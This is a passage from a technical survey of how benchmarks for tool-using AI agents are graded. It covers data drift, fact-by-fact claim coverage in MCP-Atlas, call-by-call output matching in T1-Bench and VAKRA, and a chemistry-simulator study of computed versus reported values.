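### When both runs are right but the data differ

The two agents start together but make their calls at different times. The reference agent follows a short list of steps, while the other agent may first try several tools. Raising the limit on rounds from 15 to about 25 improved success rates, so some agents evidently needed the extra rounds to recover from mistakes. The slower an agent is, the more the data can change before it makes the call that determines its answer.

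Identical calls can also return different results within a short time. *ProbeID* (2026) sent each test call to real MCP servers three times. Responses from four servers varied, including a weather server's air-quality readings and a documentation server's ranking of search results. After 24 hours, only 4 of the 59 tools showed changes beyond this initial variation, and three of those belonged to a weather server. Running two agents at once therefore does not guarantee that they receive the same data from tools like the documentation search.

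Yin and colleagues instruct the judge to accept minor variation in values that fluctuate, such as a room price of $118 instead of $120, but not to excuse material differences as a matter of timing. If a new Kubernetes issue appeared between the two searches, the lists would differ by one item. A judge applying the rule strictly would give a correct agent a 4, and the run would count as a failure.

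The tolerance can also hide real errors. In the paper's YouTube task, an agent miscopied 81,833.3333 views per minute as 81,999.9999. That is a difference of 0.2%, smaller than the difference of about 1.7% between $118 and $120. Yin and colleagues present the run as a failure, but a judge given only the two final numbers has no way to distinguish a miscopied rate from a change in the view count.

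The evaluators could run the reference plan again after the agent finishes. If the two reference answers differ, the data probably changed during the test, and the evaluators could discard the run or accept either answer. They could also send both agents' calls through a shared cache, so that identical calls always get identical results. Neither method would help when the agents use different but reasonable search phrases.

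### Other remedies for drift

Benchmark designers have tried several other ways to keep the tools and the true values in step.

| Remedy | Tools the agent uses | Source of the true values | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reference run | Live | A second agent following a plan | Reference errors; runs are not exactly repeatable |
| Query at grading time | Live | A script that calls the source | Code for each kind of answer; data can change before grading |
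| Replay | Recorded | The recording | No real response to a call that nobody recorded |
| Replica | A local copy of the service | Fixed data in the copy | Only part of the real service's behavior |

*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has 231 tasks on 11 real servers and grades them with 84 evaluators, small scripts that check answers or their format. Of these, 32 compare answers with fixed values, such as historical stock prices. Another 48 are dynamic, meaning they fetch current values at grading time, such as a flight price or the number of issues in a repository. The remaining four check only the format.

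Luo and colleagues rejected LLM judges partly because a judge's knowledge is out of date. LiveMCP-101 avoids this problem by giving its judge a fresh reference, but their other concerns, that judges favor certain writing styles and invent facts, still apply. The scripts that Luo and colleagues use instead can fail an agent that finds the right information but presents it in the wrong format. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 51.3% of the format checks, while Claude Sonnet 4 passed 98.3%.

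Nine of the 15 models in the breakdown did better on the dynamic checks than on the fixed ones. GPT-5, for example, passed 66.0% of the dynamic checks and 61.9% of the fixed ones. If drift between the agent's call and the grader's query caused many false failures, models should do worse on the dynamic checks, so these results give no sign of a serious problem. The evidence is weak, though, because the two kinds of check cover different questions.

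But fresh ground truth does not make scores from different dates comparable. In the original tests, GPT-5 succeeded on 67.5% of the financial tasks, 30.3% of those about code repositories and 33.3% of those about locations. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) later tested the newer GPT-5.2 in *ToolGate* with the same basic prompting method, ReAct, and report 65.0%, 24.2% and 18.9% respectively. GPT-5.2 may really be worse at these tasks, but the live services or details of the setup may also have changed. Running the older model again alongside the newer one would help separate these explanations.

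MCPVerse, the benchmark with the oracle mode, uses scripts to fetch current answers and an LLM judge to decide only whether the agent's answer means the same as the fetched one. This avoids both a model-produced reference and strict formatting rules. The set of tools can still change, though, because providers can add or withdraw tools at any time, as Lei and colleagues note. Installing a fixed version of a server doesn't fully prevent changes either. When *ProbeID* reinstalled four servers at their recorded versions, three tools behaved differently. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) also uses real servers but checks answers against lists of facts written in advance, so those facts must stay true.

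Frozen tools make scores much easier to repeat. *DynamicMCPBench* scores agents against stored reference runs and replays the recordings instead of querying the servers again, so a score does not depend on the day of grading. Any replay runs into difficulty when an agent takes a sensible route that nobody recorded. The benchmark must then return an error, which penalizes a valid route; invent a response, which may give the agent false data; or call the live service, which lets the data drift again.

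A replica can respond to calls that nobody has recorded. Pysklo and colleagues built local copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services from their public documentation, and every run starts from identical data. They tested the copies against the real services but aimed to match them only on the kinds of request that their tasks require, so an agent that tries something unusual may get a response that the real service would not give. Replicas work well for records that designers can invent, such as a company's calendar or customer 417's orders. They work less well for YouTube searches and flight prices, because a copy would need realistic data and a ranking system that the public documentation does not describe.

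## MCP-Atlas: grading an answer fact by fact

A benchmark can avoid much of the trouble with drift by asking only questions whose answers stay the same. Chaithanya Bandi, Razvan-Gabriel Dumitru and colleagues did this in *MCP-Atlas*. Experts wrote each request together with a list of facts that a correct answer must contain. One question fixes its date by asking about the two most populous American cities "as of 2025". The databases and file stores hold the same data in every run.

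The benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers with 220 tools. For each task, an agent gets 6 to 37 tools, about 15 on average, and needs about four of them. The rest are plausible distractors. The requests never name a tool or a server, and 98.6% of the tasks require tools from at least two servers.

In one task, a model must find the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, as well as the start date and locality of the user's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. The experts' solution takes three calls. The first finds the paper. The second searches the user's workspace in Notion, a note-taking and database app, and returns a database identifier, which the third uses to query the campaigns. Only the third call depends on an earlier one, so the chain has a single hop. The model GLM 4.5 found the abstract but looked for the campaigns in another data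 store, which held records about a construction company. It then replied that it couldn't find any campaign data.

Every task comes with a reference trajectory like this one, listing the calls, their arguments and the evidence they returned. The revised paper of May 2026 gives an average of 9.8 steps per trajectory, but the leaderboard run by Scale AI, the benchmark's developer, still lists three to six calls per task. An expert runs the calls to confirm that the task is solvable. The researchers also use the trajectory to check that the task needs tools and to diagnose failures, but never to decide whether an agent passes.

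### Coverage and the pass mark

A pass depends only on the facts in the agent's final answer. The lists contain between 1 and 23 facts, with an average of 4.7. An LLM judge reads the request, the final answer and one fact at a time, and gives 1 if the answer contains the fact, 0.5 if it is partly right and 0 if it is wrong or missing. For a task with *n* facts that earn credits *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

- claim coverage = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*
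- pass = 1 if claim coverage is at least 0.75, and 0 otherwise

A task with four facts shows what this allows:

| Credit for the four facts | Claim coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | Pass |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | Pass |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | Pass |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 | Fail |

An agent can therefore pass without one of the four facts, so a pass does not mean that it retrieved everything the user asked for. The number of facts an agent can miss completely and still pass depends on the length of the list. It is zero for lists of up to three facts, one for lists of four to seven, and five for a list of 23.

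In the shop example, the run that picked the wrong order got three of five values right, so its coverage would be 0.6 and it would fail. If the agent had found the right order but miscopied its total, coverage would be 0.8 and the run would pass, even though the user would have a wrong total.

Claim coverage is similar to field accuracy but adds half credit, and neither metric penalizes extra false statements. Because the judge considers one listed fact at a time, an invented detail would not lower an agent's score unless it contradicted a listed fact.

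Bandi and colleagues also report how many tasks each model would pass at a lower and a higher threshold. These are six of the 20 models, with pass rates in percent:

| Model | Pass at 0.50 | Pass at 0.75 | Pass at 0.90 | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.6 | 82.2 | 71.2 | 0.862 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5 | 79.1 | 63.2 | 0.838 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 78.2 | 61.8 | 0.839 |
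| GPT-5.5 | 90.2 | 75.3 | 56.4 | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 70.6 | 48.9 | 0.785 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 27.1 | 0.517 |

The 0.90 threshold is close to exact match for most tasks. With four facts or fewer, every fact must earn full credit, and with five to nine, only one can drop to half credit. GPT-5.4's pass rate falls 21.7 points when the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.90, so nearly a third of its passes at 0.75 were answers with a noticeable gap or error. For Muse Spark, that share is about 13%.

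The paper defends the 0.75 threshold by arguing that it barely affects the ranking of models. The rank correlation between the 0.50 and 0.75 results is 0.965, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the published pass rates give about 0.98 between 0.75 and 0.90. GPT-5.4 is the main exception, falling from seventh place to eleventh. The threshold therefore matters little when choosing between models, though it matters a great deal for measuring how often an agent returns complete information.

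### Should the route count?

Bandi and colleagues grade only the answer because an agent can often find the same fact in several ways. Their servers include Wikipedia and three web search tools, Brave, Exa and DuckDuckGo. An agent that finds a museum's founding year through one of these has succeeded even if the expert used another. Repeated calls, failed calls and calls in an unexpected order don't lower the agent's score if the answer is right.

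Writing a list of facts takes less work than writing a program to check each task, and MCP-Atlas notes that benchmarks with custom checking programs have stayed below 250 tasks. The judge also answers a narrower question than in LiveMCP-101, where it rates the whole result, so an answer is less likely to gain credit for being long or polished.

This grading can credit an agent for a correct answer even if the agent didn't retrieve the evidence. For the question about American cities, one of the facts listed in *MCP-Atlas* is that the two most populous are New York and Los Angeles, which almost any language model could state from memory. The authoring rules require that a model be unable to solve the whole task from its own knowledge, but individual facts can still be common knowledge. The pass mark makes this matter more, because an agent that already knows one of four facts can pass by retrieving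 two of the other three.

Other facts are much better evidence. In the advertising task, three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, and the list includes their start dates: 24 June 2022, 20 September 2019 and 9 September 2017. These dates come from a database made for the benchmark and would be hard to guess, so an agent that reports all three has almost certainly queried the right records.

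Scale AI has released 500 of the 1,000 tasks, with their facts and reference trajectories, and keeps the rest private. Most models score higher on the public half. Scale AI gives GPT-5.4's pass rate as 75.4% on the public tasks and 70.6% on all tasks, which implies 65.8% on the private ones. Models may have learned some public answers in training. But o3 Pro, a much older model, has nearly as large a gap (48.8% against an implied 40.2%), and Muse Spark has almost none, so the public tasks may just be easier for some models.

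Two additional checks would show how often agents pass without retrieving the evidence, and neither would penalize an unusual sequence of tool calls. The first is to run each model without tools, as Zhuang and colleagues did for ToolQA, and see which facts it still gets right. The second is to look for each credited fact in the tool outputs from the agent's own trajectory. T1-Bench and VAKRA go further and compare tool outputs with those of a reference.

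### Results for 20 models

In the May 2026 paper, Meta's Muse Spark passed the most tasks (82.2%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the fewest (40.2%). Some of this difference is due to the settings, since Muse Spark ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 at its default. With 1,000 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 2 to 3 points, much smaller than on LiveMCP-101.

Bandi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each judge every answer, and used Gemini's verdicts for the main results. A model's pass rate differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Muse Spark came first under all three judges, but Claude Opus 4.7 was second under Gemini 3.1 Pro, third under GPT-5.4 and fifth under Claude Opus 4.6.

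The judges showed no clear tendency to favor their own answers. GPT-5.4 gave its own answers a lower pass rate than either of the other judges did. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored its own answers about 2 points higher than the other judges did, but it scored most models higher by about the same amount.

Changes to the harness and the judge can affect scores more than the choice between three current judges. In April 2026, Scale AI replaced the judge, added retries after temporary tool errors, and changed the limit from 20 turns to 100 tool calls. It then re-scored every model on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate rose from 62.3% in the earlier version of the paper to 69.8% under the new method, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

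### What went wrong in the failed runs

The 20 models failed about 6,900 times in total. For each failure, an LLM judge compared the agent's trajectory with the reference trajectory and chose one main cause from 11. Four of these concern tool calls:

- wrong or missing arguments (6.9% of failures)
- a tool that could not supply the information (9.0%)
- no tool calls at all (10.5%)
- failure to recover from a tool error (10.3%)

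Together they account for 36.7%. The other seven, which the paper groups as "cognitive", account for 63.3%. These are misunderstanding the task, ignoring a condition in the request, stopping early, misreading a result, combining results wrongly, using faulty logic and inventing facts.

The 63.3% of failures labeled cognitive can include wrong tool calls. In the paper's example of ignoring a condition, an agent should have looked only for premium units built in 2017 but queried all units from all years. This failure is labeled cognitive even though the query itself was wrong. The agent in LiveMCP-101 that searched for Chase instead of Target would probably also count as misunderstanding the task, although the visible error was a wrong argument.

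Never calling a tool is the clearest failure to retrieve anything. It was the main cause of 40.1% of o3 Pro's failures, or about 22% of all its tasks. Better models usually did call tools, and several of them stopped too soon. In the shop example, an agent stops early if it finds the order and its total but answers without looking up the warehouse. The paper gives early stopping as a share of failures, and multiplying by the failure rate gives its share of all tasks:

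| Model | Tasks failed | Early stopping, share of failures | Early stopping, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% | 41.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36.3% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Early stopping almost disappeared in the newer models, but their pass rates rose by much less than early stopping fell. GPT-5.5's early-stopping rate was 11.3 percentage points lower than GPT-5.4's, but its pass rate was only 4.7 points higher, so other failures must have become more common.

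One of these was faulty synthesis, in which an agent gets the right outputs but combines or interprets them wrongly, for instance by averaging the wrong column of a table. It caused 19.8% of GPT-5.5's failures and 25.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's, or about 5% of all tasks for each model. Bandi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty for the best agents has moved from collecting the evidence to using it. That is plausible, since an agent that no longer stops halfway has more results to combine and so more chances to make a mistake.

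A change in the labelling could also produce part of this pattern. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 come from three different companies, yet all three have a smaller share of wrong-tool failures than any of the other 17 models (at most 4.0%, against at least 6.6%) and a larger share of failures with wrong or missing arguments (at least 11.6%, against at most 9.5%). The models may have changed in the same way, but the results would look much the same if the diagnosing judge had applied the labels differently to these three. Rerunning the diagnosis on all 20 models at once would help settle this.

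The diagnosis has had little human validation. For the earlier version of the paper, three people sorted 100 failed tasks into four broad categories, and the LLM judge agreed with their majority on 78%. The revised paper uses 11 labels and reports no human check of them. More labels leave more room for disagreement. For example, when GLM 4.5 failed to find the advertising campaigns, it searched in the wrong place and then gave up without trying Notion, which could count as using the wrong tool or as stopping early.

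The choice of classification scheme can reverse the main finding. In the earlier version, problems with tool use caused 56.7% of failures on average and were the largest category for every model. The share for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 47.5% in that version to 29.9% in the current one. The models tested, their run limits and the definitions all changed between versions, so the 63.3% figure is better read as a rough result of one classification than as a stable fact about agents.

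The diagnosis also covers only runs with coverage below 0.75. An agent that stops before finding the last of five facts scores 0.8, passes and never gets a label, so early stopping is probably more common than the table shows. The judge must choose one of 11 causes, none of which is an error in the list of facts or in the scoring, so it attributes failures caused by such errors to the agent. An independent audit that included MCP-Atlas, described further on, looked for these errors.

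### Scores in autumn 2026

Newer models have moved the top score closer to the maximum. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reported a pass rate of 83.6% for the model of that name, slightly above Muse Spark's. By late October, the leaderboard at Scale AI had five models above that:

| Model | Pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | ±1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | ±2.05 |
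| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | ±2.10 |
| Qwen3.8 | 84.5% | ±2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% | ±2.15 |

It had no scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

The benchmark no longer separates the top three models. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 5 are 2.3 points apart. If the errors in their scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or about 2.9 points. Muse Spark 1.1 is probably better than GLM 5.3, which scored 3.9 points lower, but a change of judge could shift either score by several points. The benchmark still distinguishes all five models from those of a year earlier.

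A higher pass threshold would probably separate the top models more clearly. In the May results, Muse Spark led Claude Opus 4.7 by 3.1 points at the 0.75 threshold and by 8.0 points at 0.90. The higher threshold also better measures whether an agent found everything the user asked for, but the leaderboard ranks models only by their pass rate at 0.75.

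## T1-Bench and VAKRA: comparing tool outputs call by call

A grader that reads the tool outputs can check whether the agent retrieved the facts in its answer, which MCP-Atlas does not check. The strictest version runs every call in the reference and requires the agent to have received exactly the same outputs.

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty et al., 2026) applies this test to simulated customer service. One language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a hotel room and a rental car. The agent under test searches, filters, books and cancels with up to 76 tools, all running on fixed data. The 525 scenarios fall into 25 settings. Eleven settings involve a single service, such as bars or flights, and the other 14 combine two to eleven services. For each scenario, an annotator wrote the customer's goal and a program that makes the necessary calls, and a second person reviewed both.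 The program is an oracle script, though the paper doesn't use that term.

### The T1-Bench pass rule

The grader compares the agent's run with the script's calls in three ways:

- tool recall = reference calls for which the agent called the same tool / all reference calls
- parameter recall = reference parameters that the agent reproduced / all reference parameters
- output match = reference calls whose exact output appears anywhere in the run / all reference calls

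If the script calls a tool twice, the agent must also call it twice to get full tool recall. For parameter recall, the grader pairs each reference call with the agent's most similar call to the same tool. A conversation passes only if all three measures equal 1.

Output match alone would accept any tool that returned the right output, but under the pass rule, a run that used a different tool fails on tool recall. Output match still catches errors that the other two measures miss. For example, an agent can reproduce every reference parameter but add one of its own, such as a price limit that removes the right hotel from the results, or it can apply the right filter to the wrong earlier search.

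None of the three measures penalizes extra calls. An agent that books the wrong hotel and then the right one can still pass.

### T1-Bench results

Each of the 12 models attempted every scenario three times. These are some of the results, in percent except for the last column:

| Model | Tool recall | Parameter recall | Output match | Passed at least once | Passed all three times | Helpfulness (1–5) |
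|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 61.3 | 41.1 | 4.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 34.5 | 4.98 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 94.6 | 86.1 | 76.4 | 56.0 | 28.4 | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 68.9 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 74.4 | 62.8 | 50.7 | 20.4 | 7.2 | 4.38 |

The helpfulness scores come from an LLM judge, which rated Claude Opus 4.6 almost perfect even though the model failed every attempt on about half the scenarios. Either the judge misses retrieval errors or the pass rule fails good conversations. Winata and colleagues had people rate 60 conversations, but only for helpfulness and coherence, so the ratings do not show how many of the failures were justified.

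The ranking gives some reason to doubt the pass rule. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest Gemma model in the test, passed at least once on more scenarios than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The settings may explain part of this, since GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort and another Gemma model simulated the customers. But the rule also favors agents that take the same steps as the annotator over agents that find different ones.

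No model passed a single attempt at the scenarios that combine eight or eleven services. Winata and colleagues attribute this to the additional tools and the switching between services. However, there are only ten of these scenarios, and all include restaurants, which agents hardly ever got right even on their own. The average pass rate for a single attempt was 2.3% on restaurant scenarios, compared with 66.2% on dessert shops. Restaurants may be so hard because they have 15 tools, more than any other service. A flaw in the restaurant references would produce the same pattern, so those references are worth checking before treating the zeros as evidence of a limit on chain length.

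### VAKRA's looser comparison

VAKRA, a benchmark from IBM, checks whether the agent's outputs contain the reference information, without requiring identical outputs. It has more than 8,000 tools covering 62 subjects, from airlines to ice hockey. The tools run locally on fixed databases, so the data doesn't drift.

Most of VAKRA's multi-hop tasks take fewer calls than the three to seven dependent calls described in IBM's *Introducing VAKRA*. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.04 reference calls, and a maximum of five, for the 869 multi-hop tasks in the test set. A separate group of tasks, in which the agent filters and sorts a table step by step, has longer chains that average about four calls and go up to ten.

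According to the paper, the grader first reruns the agent's calls and pools the outputs. A program then checks whether the pool contains all the information in the reference outputs. If the result is unclear, for instance because two dates have different formats, an LLM judge decides whether the agent retrieved everything required. For runs that pass, the judge then checks whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer and is supported by the tool outputs. The judge is GPT-OSS-120B, which is also one of the models tested.

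IBM Research's leaderboard page, *VAKRA*, describes a more lenient procedure. If the tool outputs do not match exactly, the judge compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer, then checks that the agent's tool outputs support it. In the shop example, suppose the user asks only for the city and the agent picks order 9048. The run should fail under the paper's procedure because the agent never fetches order 9052. It could still pass under the leaderboard's procedure, because "Leeds" is the correct answer and the record for warehouse W3 supports it.

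### VAKRA results by number of hops

Naik and colleagues report that every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half of its accuracy as chains lengthened. IBM Research's *Inside VAKRA* (2026), an earlier analysis of fewer models, found one drop at two hops and another at three or more. The averages for one-call and multi-hop tasks give an idea of the size of the first drop (all figures are percentages):

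| Model | One-call tasks | Multi-hop tasks | Square of the one-call score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3 | 36.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5 | 38.1 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 22.6 |

The last column shows the expected score if a multi-hop task were two independent one-call tasks. All four models scored at least that high. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions, but it gives no sign that linking the calls added difficulty for these models.

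Some weaker models had trouble linking one call to the next. Llama 3.3 70B averaged only 1.13 calls per multi-hop task, so it must often have stopped before the end of the chain. When a call needed a value from an earlier output, it supplied the right one 7.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5.5.

### One broad query in place of three narrow ones

Suppose a user asks for the total, shipping date and warehouse of order 9052. The reference makes three calls, one for each detail, and receives 84.50, 3 March and W3. The agent fetches the whole order record in one call and reports all three values correctly.

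| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and parameter recall (T1-Bench) | Fail, 0/3 | The agent called none of the three tools |
| Output match (T1-Bench) | Fail, 0/3 | The record is not identical to any of the three outputs |
| Outputs contain the reference information (VAKRA) | Pass | The record includes all three values |
| Exact match on the reported values | Pass | All three are right |

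The agent retrieved everything the user wanted, so it should pass. But VAKRA's output check would also pass an agent that downloaded the shop's entire order table. That agent would have the three values among thousands of others without having found order 9052. VAKRA therefore needs its second stage, which checks the answer.

A sample task published by IBM Research can be solved in fewer calls than the reference solution uses. The task is to find the football team with three given scores for playing style. The reference solution loads a table, filters it once for each score and then retrieves the team's name. But the loading call also returns a preview, and this table has only two rows, so an agent can see after one call that the answer is FC Barcelona. A grader that required the three filter calls would fail an agent that answered at that point.

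Listing every valid sequence of tool calls in advance would solve the problem, but *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) describes this as prohibitively expensive. Benchmark designers have tried cheaper solutions.

### Interchangeable tools

*ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups tools that do the same job into "equal function sets" and accepts any member of a set in place of the reference tool. Its collection has 2,375 tools from 491 MCP servers. A language model compared pairs of tools with similar descriptions, and a program joined the matching pairs into 145 candidate sets. A model and people then checked these sets using realistic requests, which reduced them to 95.

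Joining pairs can put tools that are not equivalent in the same set. Suppose one tool finds orders by number, a second finds them by email address, and a third accepts either. The model might reasonably match the third tool with each of the others, and the program would then put all three in one set, although the first two cannot replace each other. The human check should remove some of these errors. The method can also miss equivalent tools whose descriptions use different words, and an agent that chose one of them would lose credit.

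Equal function sets would not help the agent that fetched the whole order record, because they only allow one tool to be swapped for another, and this agent replaced three calls with one. ETOM also scores only the choice of tools, so an agent loses no points for calling the right tool with the wrong customer number. Its score combines the share of required tools that the agent chose with the share of the agent's choices that were required. The best score was 82.6% for chains within one server, which average 2.9 steps, and 55.1% for chains across servers, which average 3.8 steps.

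### Checkpoints for effects and values

*DynamicMCPBench*, published in July 2026, uses two kinds of checkpoint. A tool-effect checkpoint requires the agent to call one of a set of interchangeable tools with suitable arguments. A value-produced checkpoint requires a particular value to appear in a tool result, whichever tool returned it.

The agent that fetched the whole record would pass value checkpoints for 84.50, 3 March and W3, but it would fail tool checkpoints unless each one listed the broad tool as an alternative. In the benchmark, 84.5% of tool checkpoints list a single tool, with no alternatives. An audit confirmed that the listed alternatives are equivalent but did not look for missing ones. Under replay, a broad query that the reference run never made would return an error anyway.

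These limits make a failure much less informative than a pass. When people reviewed one model's results on all 750 tasks, they agreed with the grader 74% of the time and confirmed about 95% of the passes. Together with the model's published pass rate of 48.5%, these figures imply that the reviewers disputed nearly half of its failures.

Strict grading may also account for part of the decline in scores on longer chains. Across 24 models, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell from 39% for chains of one or two tools to 13% for chains of five or more. Longer chains usually have more checkpoints, and the grader can reject a valid route at any of them.

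Value checkpoints can instead pass a run that should fail. Every order shipped from warehouse W3 has "W3" in its record, so an agent that wrongly fetched order 9048 would still satisfy a checkpoint for "W3". Because DynamicMCPBench never grades the final answer, a run can also pass when the agent tells the user the wrong total.

### What scoring the route adds

*TRAJECT-BENCH* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of valid routes by removing tools that duplicate one another. It has 1,228 tools and 5,670 requests, each needing from three to more than ten tools. It scores the choice of tools, their arguments and, where calls depend on one another, their order. It reports final-answer accuracy separately.

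The separate scores help explain why an answer is wrong. Suppose three agents all give the wrong total for a customer's newest order. One called the warehouse tool instead of the order tool, another typed 9025 instead of 9052, and the third fetched an order before listing the customer's orders, so it had to guess the order number. All three get a final-answer score of zero, but each developer has a different problem to fix.

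Scoring an agent's tool calls can also show when it answered correctly without retrieving the answer. He et al. cite earlier research in which models called the wrong tools and still answered correctly from their own knowledge. Naik et al. saw similar behavior in GPT-OSS-120B, which tended to skip the search when a question needed only one document.

Removing duplicate tools makes the grading clearer but the test less realistic, because real servers, like those in MCP-Atlas, often have overlapping tools. Scoring the route is most useful for diagnosing failures, or when the route is part of the task. Some VAKRA tasks forbid certain sources, and an agent that uses one fails even if its answer is right.

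### When an identical output is good evidence

An output identical to the reference's is strong evidence that the agent retrieved the right result if few other calls could have produced it. The full record of order 9052 is unlikely to come from a request for anything else, but thousands of different requests could return an empty list. Suppose the reference checks order 9052 for returns and finds none. An agent that checks order 9048 instead may get the same empty list, and output match would count this as a success. T1-Bench would catch the mistake through parameter recall, which is the best argument for its strict pass rule.

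Even a distinctive output does not show that the agent used the information, which a later test with a chemistry simulator checks separately. VAKRA's one-call tasks show how often agents make the right call and still fail:

| Model | Right tool and arguments | Correct, supported answer | Share of correct calls that ended in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 70.4% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.8% | 60.3% | 26% |
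| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 49.5% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.3% | 47.5% | 35% |
| Granite 4 Small | 58.1% | 50.0% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash made the right call equally often, but GPT-5.5's rate of correct answers was 10 percentage points higher. A grader that checked only the calls and their outputs would have rated them the same. For all five models, most of the wrong answers that followed right calls contained information that neither the question nor the tool output supported. In the rest, the model misread or truncated a long output.

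## A chemistry simulator: values computed, seen and reported

When an agent makes a single call, a grader can check one output against one answer, as in VAKRA's one-call tasks. Errors are harder to diagnose when an agent runs a scientific program several times and reads only parts of the results. If its final number is wrong, the agent may never have computed the right value, may have computed it but not read it, or may have read it but reported something else.

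*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases using PHREEQC, an open-source program that calculates the chemistry of water, such as its acidity or the minerals that dissolve in it. The agent gets a description of a solution, then has up to 24 steps to write an input file, run PHREEQC, read the results and pick one of four answers.

The questions come from *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026). Before reusing its 200 questions, the team ran each one in PHREEQC and kept the 158 whose printed result matched the option marked correct and no other. Of the 42 they dropped, 17 had results that changed with the program's numerical settings, nine lacked units and one had the wrong option marked correct. The questions' author agreed that all 42, about a fifth of the expert-written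 benchmark, were defective.

PHREEQC is deterministic: the same input file and chemical database always give the same results. The researchers could therefore rebuild the input files from 5,773 trajectories and rerun all 11,007 simulator calls. Of the 5,009 reruns they could compare with a stored report, 4,971 matched it exactly and the other 38 differed only in the order of lines. Unlike an oracle script, which shows what the correct calls return, the reruns show what the agent's own calls returned, including parts the agent never opened. A program can then search these results for the right value, so no person or LLM judge has to interpret the trajectory.

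### Build, exposure and closure

The analysis covers the 137 questions with numerical answers and uses three rates:

- build = the share of trajectories in which the agent's own simulations printed the right value
- exposure = of those, the share in which a tool result showed the agent that value
- closure = of those, the share in which the agent answered correctly

Then:

accuracy = build × exposure × closure + *u*

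where *u* is the share of trajectories with a correct answer although the agent never saw the right value.

Zhang and colleagues mainly compare two ways of delivering PHREEQC's report. In one, the harness pastes the report into the tool result, keeping only the beginning and end if it exceeds 100,000 characters. In the other, it leaves the report in a file and returns a table of contents with line numbers, so that the agent can read the lines it needs. Many harnesses now put long outputs in files to save space in the model's context, the text it can process at once. For GPT-5.2, the two methods give:

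- report in context: 0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953 ≈ 0.60
- report in a file: 0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824 ≈ 0.47

GPT-5.2 computed the right value almost as often when the report was in a file, but it saw it less often and used it much less often. Its accuracy on the numerical questions fell by 11.4 points. The researchers attribute 7.7 of those points to closure and 2.5 to exposure.

| Model | Report | Never opened | Build | Exposure | Closure | Accuracy, all 158 questions |
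|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | File | 10.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Context | – | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | File | 41.8% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Context | – | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | File | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Context | – | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | File | 53.0% | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 55.5% |

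The last column includes the 21 questions without numerical answers, so it does not follow directly from the three rates.

The term *u* can be large. With the report in context, GPT-5.1's three rates multiply to 0.49, but it answered 65.8% of all questions correctly. Even if it got all 21 non-numerical questions right, it must have answered at least 11% of the numerical ones correctly without seeing the value. Most such answers came from picking the nearest option when the simulated value matched none of them. A human PHREEQC user who could answer "none of these" did so on 13 of 75 questions, got 60 right and chose a wrong option on two.

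Lucky guesses also make it harder to interpret a finding in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, that agents with the simulator fail some questions they had answered correctly without it. GPT-5.2 answered 55 of the 200 questions correctly without the simulator, then failed 24 of those with it. But 55 correct answers is an accuracy of 27.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so most of them were probably luck. With the simulator, GPT-5.2 got 56% of those 55 questions right and 54% of all 200, so there is little sign that the simulator caused it to fail questions it could otherwise answer reliably.

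### A pH of 2.75065

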